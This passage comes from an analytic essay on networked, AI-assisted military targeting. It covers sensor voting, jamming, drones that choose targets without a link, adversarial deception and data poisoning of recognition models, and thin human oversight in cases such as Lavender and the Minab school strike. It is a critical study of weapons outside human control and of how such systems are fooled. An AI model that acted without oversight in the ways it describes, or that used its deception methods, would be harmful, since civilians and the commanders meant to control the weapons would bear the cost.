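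Diversity among sensors can be worth some loss of accuracy. A majority vote of three independent sensors that are each wrong 7 percent of the time is wrong 1.4 percent of the time, slightly better than a vote of three 5 percent sensors that share a fifth of their errors. A force that buys three copies of the most accurate sensor may therefore end up with the worse network, though it would have simpler training, fewer spare parts to stock, and one model to test after an update instead of three.

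In the example network, the money is best spent on the fusion model, because every track passes through it. A second fusion model from another firm, trained on other data, could run alongside the first, and the network could send any disagreement to the approvers. If each model misidentifies 5 percent of tracks and their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5 percent. The approvers would then have about 19 disagreements to settle on a night with 200 tracks, and this number rises as the two models become more independent.

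## Lost links, deception and compromised nodes

A second fusion model can expose the first one's mistakes only while both are connected to the approvers and nobody has tampered with either. An enemy will try to undermine both conditions by jamming radio links, feeding sensors false signals and hacking computers.

### Stopping or acting on old data

Links also fail without enemy action. In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tried out NGC2, the US Army's new command network, in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that hardware overheated and connections dropped fairly often, and that some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as backups for their new tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

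When a network splits into parts that can't reach each other, each part can either stop until the link returns or carry on with the last data it received. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no design can avoid this choice, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a formal version in 2002. They showed that during a split, a system can't both answer every request and guarantee that all its parts use the same current data. Stopping for ten minutes is tolerable for a bank's cash machines, but it may let a raid past an air-defence post.

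Position reports go out of date fast. Ten seconds after its last report, a drone that flies at 50 metres a second can be anywhere within 500 metres of the reported position, an area of about 0.8 square kilometres. After a minute the area is 28 square kilometres. Software can predict the current position, as the AWACS computer did over Iraq, but the operators need to know that the position shown is a guess. An identification stays valid for longer, since a tank remains a tank, but the circumstances that made an attack acceptable, such as an empty street, can change in seconds.

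### One target attacked twice, or not at all

Suppose jamming splits the example network in two. The northern half has the long-range radar, the three models, the approvers, and launchers 1 and 2. The southern half has the short-range radar, the thermal camera, and launchers 3 and 4. Without the models, the southern launchers get no orders, so the town loses half its firepower even though every machine still works. To prevent this, the town buys a spare of each model for the south and posts a second team of approvers there.

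Both halves can now fight alone, so when a hostile drone comes within range of both, each team accepts it as a target and each half launches a missile. The undivided network would have sent only one. The extra missile costs money, and if the first has already destroyed the drone, the second may turn towards something else or come down on the town.

The designers therefore add a rule that when the network splits, the northern half attacks targets north of the river and the southern half attacks targets south of it. Then a drone flies along the river, where each radar can misplace it by up to 150 metres. The northern radar puts it 100 metres south of the river and the southern radar puts it 100 metres north, so each half leaves it to the other. If each half also covered the first 150 metres beyond the river, no drone would be missed, but both halves would again attack some of the same drones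 near the river.

An order to abort can be lost too. Suppose that, before the split, the northern approvers accept an aircraft as a target and the assignment model orders launcher 3 to fire in 12 seconds. The link fails at second 5. At second 8 the airfield telephones to say the aircraft is an air ambulance, and the approvers withdraw their approval. The abort reaches launchers 1 and 2, which had no order to fire, but not launcher 3, which fires at second 12.

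The approvers can't even be sure this will happen. If they receive no acknowledgement, either the abort or the acknowledgement may have been lost. Sending more acknowledgements can't remove the uncertainty, because the last message can always be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem.

One remedy is to make every order lapse unless the network keeps renewing it. If the network sends launcher 3 a renewal every second and the launcher cancels the order after missing three in a row, the order lapses at second 8 without anyone sending an abort. If ordinary radio trouble gives each renewal an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, about 1 percent of 12-second orders lapse by accident. A jammer that raises the loss to 60 percent makes 78 percent of them lapse, so the rule that protects the air ambulance also gives the enemy a way to stop the launcher from firing.

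### Fallback rules for a weapon in flight

A launcher on the ground can hold its fire indefinitely, but a drone in the air will run out of battery or fuel, so its designers or operators have to decide before take-off what it will do if the link fails. The table compares five rules for an armed drone that already has an approved target.

| Rule when the link fails | Military cost | Danger to civilians |
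|---|---|---|
| Return | The attack fails, though the drone may fly again | Low near the target; an armed drone may get lost on the way home if jamming also blocks satellite navigation |
| Hold, by circling until the link returns | The target may leave, and defenders have time to shoot | Low at first, but the drone needs another rule for when its battery runs down |
| Self-destruct | The attack fails and the drone is gone | Depends on who is below |
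| Finish the last order | Low against a building; a moving target may have gone | Low if nothing has changed; otherwise nobody can call off the attack |
| Choose a target on board | Lowest, because jamming the link no longer stops the attack | Depends on the recognition model and on who is in the area; nobody can check its choice |

When a weapon loses its link, the danger depends as much on where it is as on the rule it follows. If it carries out an order to hit a bridge, the result is much like firing an ordinary missile, but if its target is a truck that has since driven into a village, it may kill the villagers. Letting a weapon choose its own targets over trenches that civilians left long ago could be less dangerous than having it self-destruct above a market. Commanders can set different rules for different areas, but they need to know before take-off roughly where the link will fail.

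### How jamming favours choice on board

Suppose an army sends ten drones and a jammer cuts the link to seven. If those seven return, hold or self-destruct, only three attack. If they instead choose targets on board and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, they add 5.6 successful attacks on average. Commanders dislike programming drones to return because it lets the enemy reduce the number that attack by jamming them. But if one in twenty on-board choices is a civilian object, the seven drones make an average of 0.35 such mistakes per raid, or about one every three raids. The army will notice the extra hits but may never learn of the mistakes, because the jammed drones sent no video.

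Manufacturers already sell systems designed to keep working when the link to the operator fails. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that choose the final target within limits people have set from weapons that do so only when the link fails. A Ukrainian company, TAF Drones, offers a "Last Mile module" meant to keep a drone on target through jamming. In South Korea, Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, which can capture fixed targets without its operator in an emergency. Hanwha advertises that the missile was trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and they question whether that is enough. They also raise concerns about how armed drones behave when they lose contact with their swarm or its leader, which they say is still hard to assess.

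Signal disruption affects both armies' drones in Ukraine. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, citing Ars Technica, reports that Russian jamming increasingly forces Ukrainian drones to navigate and recognise objects on their own. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by camera because Ukraine disrupts satellite navigation.

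There are ways to counter jamming without letting the drone choose its own target, however. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, so the pilot can still see the video and steer. The cable limits range and can snag or break. Another partial solution, and the most common use of machine vision so far, is software that only steers the drone to a target the pilot has picked. The pilot still chooses the target but can't change it after the link fails.

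### The ten-drone test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, of a test about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with instructions to attack whatever their software recognised there. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* recounts that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to full autonomy. The operators had no link and no video. Kokhanovskyy called the setting "Terminator" mode and told reporters, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

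Piloted drones later inspected the site and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). No footage of the attack exists. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* reports that Kokhanovskyy was not there and attributes the test to a Ukrainian unit. Soldiers and trucks can be hit in many ways on an active front, so a later inspection is weak evidence that the AI-controlled drones hit these. Kokhanovskyy dated the test only to a counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main one around Bakhmut was in 2023. The accounts also don't explain what all ten drones hit.

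The test probably took place, but its results are unverified. The maker had little obvious reason to invent a test of something his government prohibits, although he sells drones, and officials at the same press event described talks with companies about relaxing the rules. Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, which Kokhanovskyy says is why nobody used the mode more widely. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment took no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator involved.

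León Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026), but no account describes them sharing data. They seem to have been ten single-platform weapons launched together. He argues that when a jammed drone attacks on its own, nobody can verify what it detected, even after the strike. The inspection near Bakhmut illustrates this, since it could find bodies and a truck but not the images the software had acted on.

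### The drone without an antenna

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *The New York Times* reported in August, citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, that the drone had operated without a pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside. The data were not encrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object the drone would attack.

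The missing antenna suggests on-board choice but doesn't prove it, because a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable or flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one. The target code is much stronger evidence. But it comes from one side in the war, and the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that their modules were Jetson Orins. The incident is still far better documented than the Bakhmut test. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar called the incident the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

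Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, probably a propane tank. On the way it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The deaths therefore don't show that the recognition model mistook people for something else. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, but might also have hit it or gone on to attack the petrol station. Without a link, nobody could turn the drone away after launch.

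The case also complicates the idea of on-board choice as a last resort. The drone had no antenna. Its designers accepted from the start the isolation that jamming would have imposed, and in return the drone gave off no signal for defenders to detect.

### Deception

Deception is harder to notice than jamming because reports keep arriving. An enemy can set out decoys, camouflage real targets, imitate satellite-navigation or identification signals, or alter data inside a computer. Small changes to an object or image can also mislead a trained model without fooling a person, and false examples in the training data can teach it mistakes. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, points out in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that if a system learns in use, an enemy could distort both what it observes and how it adapts.

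In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have tried to protect propane tanks by propping plastic sheeting around them at odd angles to confuse drones' image recognition. No published figures show whether this works, and a drone that fails to recognise a tank may attack something else.

The arithmetic for accidental shared errors doesn't cover deliberate ones, because an enemy chooses when errors happen and in what combination. In the earlier example, three independent sensors, each wrong about 5 percent of friendly aircraft, gave a two-of-three vote that was wrong 0.7 percent of the time. Suppose the enemy controls one sensor and makes it report every friendly aircraft as hostile. A mistake by either of the other two then makes the vote wrong, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of the time, more often than with a single uncompromised sensor. If the enemy instead makes it report every attacker as friendly,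 both uncompromised sensors must recognise the attacker, and the share of attackers the vote identifies falls from 99.3 to 90.25 percent.

### How many false sensors a vote can withstand

Without ordinary errors, all honest sensors would give the same correct report. If every sensor reports to a trusted fusion centre, a majority vote among 2f + 1 sensors is correct even if f of them are false, because the other f + 1 are honest. Three sensors can therefore withstand one false sensor, and five can withstand two.

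Without a centre, the sensors have to agree among themselves, and a faulty or compromised one can send its peers conflicting reports. In a network of three peers, A might report "hostile" to B and "friendly" to C. If B accurately relays A's report to C, C can't determine whether A sent conflicting reports or B altered the one it received, because C would receive the same messages either way. With a fourth peer, D, the three peers other than A can compare the reports they received from A and take the majority. If A sent them all the same report, one false relay can't change the result. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that such agreement requires at least 3f + 1 peers when up to f of them may be faulty or compromised. The problem of reaching this agreement became known as the Byzantine generals problem.

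With digital signatures, three peers are enough to deal with one that sends conflicting reports. If nobody else can forge A's signature, B can forward A's signed "hostile" to C, and C can compare it with the signed "friendly" it received from A and detect the conflict. But a signature proves only who sent a report, so a radar fooled by a decoy will still sign a false one.

| Arrangement | Sensors needed for f false ones | What three sensors can withstand |
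|---|---|---|
| Trusted fusion centre | 2f + 1 | One false sensor |
| Peers without a centre or signatures | 3f + 1 | None |

In the example network, two sensors can outvote a false third, but only because the fusion model acts as a trusted centre. If the enemy controls the fusion model, the uncompromised sensors don't help. A good decoy can also fool all three sensors without anyone breaking into them. The split makes false readings harder to detect, because the northern half has only one sensor and nothing to compare it with. The southern half's two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is wrong.

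### The Army's memo on NGC2

Ordinary computer security determines how many nodes an enemy could take over at once. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official in the US Army's Chief Information Office, signed an internal memo on the NGC2 prototype. He recommended treating it as "very high risk", because an adversary was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, says he found that any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

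The memo criticised the Army's working practices as well as the software. Chiulli described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

For a vote among sensors, the access problem matters most. The formulas assume a limit on the number of false nodes, but if one stolen account opens every application, an intruder may be able to compromise enough nodes to exceed that limit.

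The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who was Chiulli's superior, replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities, and Collins (2025) reports that the Army worked with the developer to do so. Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, an automated digest from Particle.news, adds that Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work. The Army's defence is reasonable, since such a review is meant to find faults in a prototype, but the claim that most of the faults were fixed comes from the Army and its suppliers.

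By August 2026, Joseph Welch, who oversees the programme, had told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. That addresses the finding about unassessed applications. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically, so the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the system. Officials have been less specific about whether users can still open data they don't need.

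Automatic quarantine can disconnect a node that the defence depends on. If the tools quarantined the fusion model in the example network, the town would lose its defence, just as it would if a missile hit the computer. An enemy who can make a healthy node look suspicious can get the defenders to disconnect it.

Standardisation brings another risk. Anduril and Lockheed Martin tested separate versions of NGC2 with two divisions until June 2026, when the Army chose Anduril to lead one common data layer. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* presents this as the groundwork for rapid growth. Common software makes units easier to connect and lets engineers fix a flaw once for everyone. But until they do, every unit with that software has the same flaw, a possible common-cause failure that an enemy could trigger on purpose.

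### Attacking the whole system

Chinese military writers treat an opponent's network as a main target. Jeffrey Engstrom of the RAND Corporation surveyed their books and articles in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). The writers see modern war as a contest between "operational systems", which join command, reconnaissance, firepower, information warfare and support. On this view, an army can win by stopping the other side's system from working as a whole, without destroying most of its forces.

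Engstrom identifies four kinds of attack in this literature. Against the example network, an enemy could jam the links to interrupt the flow of information, or destroy an essential element such as the fusion computer. It could disrupt the structure that connects the parts, for example by isolating the approvers from the launchers. It could also upset the timing, so that a correct order arrives after the drone does. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a newer concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", which would use big data and artificial intelligence to find weak points in the American operational system and strike them. These sources describe what Chinese officers write and intend, but they don't show that China could carry out such attacks against an opponent who was jamming and striking back.

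Advocates of dispersed networks can fairly argue that such doctrine exists because networks are hard to defeat one machine at a time. Destroying a lone munition ends its mission. If an enemy destroys two of the example network's ten machines at random, there is a 47 percent chance that all three models survive and the network can still complete an attack. Adding a spare of each model, for thirteen machines in total, raises that chance to 96 percent. DefenseScoop reports that NGC2 is also meant to make headquarters smaller and harder to detect.

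An enemy who knows the layout will target the fusion model rather than strike at random. One hit is enough to disable it unless a spare computer also runs the model, in which case the enemy has to find and hit both computers. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási found the same pattern in 2000 in networks with a few highly connected hubs, which withstood random failures well but broke up quickly when the hubs were removed first.

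Two air wars give some idea of how much dispersal helps. In 1991 the American-led coalition broke up Iraq's centralised air-defence network within days, partly by bombing its command centres. In 1999 Serbian missile crews moved often and kept their radars off most of the time. Benjamin Lambeth, also of RAND, reports that NATO could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries in 78 days. Keeping the radars off made the batteries hard to find but also left them unable to aim, so the crews shot down only two piloted NATO aircraft in that time. A wider network might have let them fire using data from a distant radar, unless NATO jammed the link.

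## Human control spread across many people and machines

The approvers who tried to call off launcher 3's attack on the air ambulance were at their posts and knew what the target was, but they had no control over the shot. Human control is people's ability to understand, direct, limit and stop the use of force in time. In a network, different people may hold these abilities. An analyst may know what a building is for but have no say in the attack, and the officer who could stop it may never have seen her notes.

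### The person at the screen

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by saying that a human approved the attack. That shows a person was present, but not whether she was informed or had the ability and time to change the outcome.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have held their fire, but they had too little information and too little time. In the *Gettysburg* shootdown, some of the best-informed people were not at the firing controls. Whoever sent the Russian drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia chose its destination but couldn't change anything after take-off. For people to control a particular attack, one person must have the knowledge, power and time to do so, or these must be shared among people who can reach one another before the weapon fires.

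Outsiders can't easily judge how well informed an approver is. In the example network, she sees a track, a probable identity and a score. She can't tell that last week's update gave light aircraft higher scores, or that two of the reports behind a track came from the same radar. She could reject every bad recommendation and still let an attacker through if the recommender never showed it to her.

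### Many loops

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually place people "in", "on" or "out of" a decision loop. In the loop, a person must authorise each use of force. On the loop, the system finds targets and fires by itself, and a person has a limited time to veto. Out of the loop, nobody takes part or supervises.

The difference between having people "in the loop" and "on the loop" matters most when they are too busy to act. Suppose the operators have no time to review one track in five. If they are in the loop, the network doesn't attack those tracks without their approval, so some real attackers get through. If they are on the loop, the network attacks every track they don't veto, including any friendly aircraft.

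These terms suit a machine with one decision to make. The example network has several:

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Where people are |
|---|---|---|
| Which reports belong to one aircraft, and what it probably is | Fusion model | Out of the loop |
| Which tracks reach the approvers | Recommender | Out of the loop, though people may have set the threshold |
| Whether to attack a track | Approvers | In the loop |
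| Which launcher fires, and when | Weapon-assignment model | On the loop if someone can cancel in time, otherwise out |
| What the models learn from | Developers, and soldiers who train models | In the loop, weeks or months earlier |

This network has a human in the loop, but Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person at the end of such a process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on the last step draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

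### Who controls an attack that many people share

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied military targeting, argues that control over attacks was spread across many people long before AI. Her 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* examines planned air strikes, in which a commander sets the objectives, intelligence staff study possible targets, other staff choose a weapon and estimate the damage, and lawyers advise. The pilot may then release a guided bomb at coordinates that other people supplied, without seeing the building. In that case the pilot has little control over the attack, though the organisation as a whole may have a good deal.

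By this account, an approver in the example network needn't know how the recommender's threshold works, provided that somebody competent chose it and somebody still checks that it suits the town. This fairly corrects the idea that the last person in the chain should hold all the control. But Ekelhof's targeting staff can question a file and telephone the person who wrote it. In the example network, models carry out the earlier steps during an attack, and the approver can't ask the fusion model why it classified an aircraft as hostile. Dividing control among many people also doesn't guarantee sufficient control overall, because each may assume that another has done the checking.

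The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test of human control in 2018, with two conditions. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under "tracing", an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

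An engineer can test tracking by changing one morally important fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. Suppose an air ambulance takes the place of a hostile aircraft with the same speed, height and radar return. If the fusion model has no access to flight plans, it gives the ambulance the same score, and the approver, seeing the same screen, approves the attack. The network fails the tracking condition even though she is conscientious. It also fails tracing. The approver knows she will have to answer for the attack but doesn't understand the threshold. The developer who does understand it has never heard of the ambulance's route.

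This account usefully suggests repairs, such as adding flight plans to the fusion model's inputs and training approvers on the recommender's known errors. It also allows for systems with no approver, if they respond to the right reasons and a suitable person is responsible for them. Its weakness is that people's reasons conflict. A commander may want speed while a lawyer wants another look at the evidence, and someone has to decide which the system should follow.

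Bode prefers to ask about human agency, the ability to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, this ability becomes "distributed" between them and the machines, because people who start from a recommendation decide differently than they would alone. The balance depends on how people and machines work together. The approver in the example network makes a real choice, but from a list that a model has already shortened and ranked. In a larger network, several staff officers may each rely on a different program, and one program's output may be another's input. Even if each step shifts only a little of the decision to a machine, people could have little left to decide by the end.

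Bode's description fits networks better than the picture of one operator and one machine, but it doesn't specify how little human agency is too little. She suggests that armed forces map their own practices along the spectrum and treat target nomination as riskier than data processing. To do that, they would need to measure how much difference the people make, and the most obvious measure is their time.

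### Minutes per target

Suppose the recommender sends 60 nominations an hour to three approvers. Each approver gets 20, which leaves three minutes per nomination. If a proper check takes ten minutes, each hour's nominations require 600 minutes of work, or ten approvers working without breaks. Because nominations arrive unevenly, a queue would still build up.

If the three approvers insist on ten minutes for each nomination, they finish 18 in the first hour and leave 42 waiting. Their commander can find more staff, slow the attack, accept shorter checks, or have the recommender send fewer tracks. The last option moves decisions from the approvers to the recommender.

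Approvers can spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. If 50 of the 60 nominations are easy and take one minute each, the three approvers have 130 of their 180 minutes left for the ten hard ones, or 13 minutes per case. This works only if they can quickly tell which cases are hard. If they sort cases by the model's confidence score, wrong nominations with high scores will get only one minute each.

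### How many drones one person can run

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues at Brigham Young University devised a similar estimate for robots in the early 2000s, called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it back on course. The number of vehicles one person can run is

neglect time / interaction time + 1.

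If a drone can fly unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can serve five others while it flies, so one person can run six. That operator would be busy every minute. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting time to this calculation, because a vehicle may have to wait while the operator deals with another or until the operator notices that it needs help.

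The estimate also assumes that redirecting one drone creates no work on the others. Suppose instead that the drones share a search area, and each time the operator redirects one, she has to spend half a minute on each of the others to close gaps and avoid collisions. With six drones, each interaction now takes 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5 minutes, and the formula gives a maximum of only 3.2 drones. With four, each interaction takes 3.5 minutes and the maximum is 3.9, so four is still too many. With three, it takes 3 minutes and the maximum is 4.3, so she can run three drones, half the original number.

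A disturbance that affects several drones at once can be worse. If jamming means all six need attention at the same time, and each takes two minutes in turn, the last one waits ten minutes. At 20 metres a second, it could fly 12 kilometres in that time.

Maaike Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) addresses swarms too large for a person to steer each drone. The operator instead commands the group, and algorithms divide up the work. Because the group's behaviour comes from interaction between the drones, the operator may have trouble understanding what it is doing or predicting the effect of an order. Control then depends more on limits that people set in advance, such as which tasks the swarm may do and where.

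Fan-out can be highest where control is weakest. The operators of the ten drones near Bakhmut had no contact with them during the attack, so their interaction time was zero and the formula would have put no limit on how many drones they could run.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Having enough time helps only if people use it to check the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to trust that output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to miss something because the machine didn't flag it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

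In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or recommends the wrong action, using 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Some students had an aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. All 80 had gauges that were always correct, and the experimenters told them so. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65 percent of the time.

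Experience gives some protection against following a machine's wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent.

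Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, drawn from the public rather than the military, to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge trusted it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no general automation bias in experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants, who followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. Engineers therefore can't assume that the bias is constant. Bode, citing a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, notes that people defer more under pressure and stress, which suggests that laboratory experiments may underestimate the bias in war.

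If 5 percent of the recommender's 60 nominations an hour are wrong and approvers accept wrong ones as often as Skitka's students did, about two wrong nominations an hour get through. The approval rate alone wouldn't reveal this, because approvers who accept 99 percent of nominations may have an excellent recommender or may have stopped checking. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. An army could similarly insert known errors among its nominations, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a launcher.

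### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared staff working with and without software that recommends options in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In 2025, battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks, worked through simulated problems with programs from several companies. After the second experiment, the Air Force reported that the programs made recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

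That comes to about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who spent one minute on each would need five hours, so in practice a program has to select the few she sees.

Officials gave different accounts of how good the software's plans were. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that in one comparison software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. The reported faults were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. After the third experiment, the Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best program's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those from people, who took around 19 minutes.

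The improvement may be real, but the Air Force compared the best program with typical people and judged its own experiment. A tactically valid plan can still endanger civilians. Even if 97 percent of plans are valid, about a quarter of ten-option lists would contain at least one invalid plan if errors are independent (1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26). A battle manager may spot it in a calm exercise. These results are better evidence of how fast programs produce options than of how well people choose among them.

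### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed testimony about how people approve targets in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants and at one point had marked about 37,000. By their account, the main check before approval was whether the person was a man. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and served only as "a stamp of approval".

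According to the officers, the army adopted Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review the whole list in 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. A reviewer may be able to establish someone's sex in 20 seconds, but not whether a militant has passed his phone to a relative.

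The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently under its rules and international law.

Part of this dispute is about wording. Both descriptions could be accurate if the rules required an independent examination but officers treated the database's output as a target list. The testimony is anonymous, and outsiders can't check it against the military's records. But six officers gave broadly consistent accounts, and *The Guardian* reported a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence official described using machine learning to find new suspects from known ones. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a flat denial, though the official also said that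 people made the decisions.

The officers also said commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military says it assesses each strike individually. If the officers are right, commanders made one of the most consequential choices well before any nomination reached an approver, and a more careful approver would still have applied the same rule.

### A thousand targets in a day

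US Central Command (Centcom) claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Homeland Security News Wire reported. According to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the United States and Israel claimed to have struck 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of bombing against Islamic State. Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, regards this pace as evidence that people can't verify so many targets. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans had approved a US strike on an Iranian school, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, an automated digest from Particle.

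Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, doesn't by itself prove that nobody had time to look at them. Decisions could take longer than the strikes themselves, because planners had chosen many fixed sites long before. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The figures also come from the attackers, and one base can contain many targets, so they don't show how many separate sites people had to examine.

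*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, provides more direct evidence of haste. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for deciding on targets. Staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier wars, but with Maven, the targeting software, it took several minutes.

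### The school at Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials want to withhold it until at least after the US elections. Most public information about the inquiry comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have reasons to shift the blame.

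#### What the database contained

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

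The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the pictures from 2018, unless the staff had a poorer image or didn't recognise what it showed.

A July letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to the school's place on "the lists of verified targets". The word "verified" has the same defect as the label "hostile" in the example network, because people further along receive the conclusion without its date or the doubts about it.

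#### What commanders did

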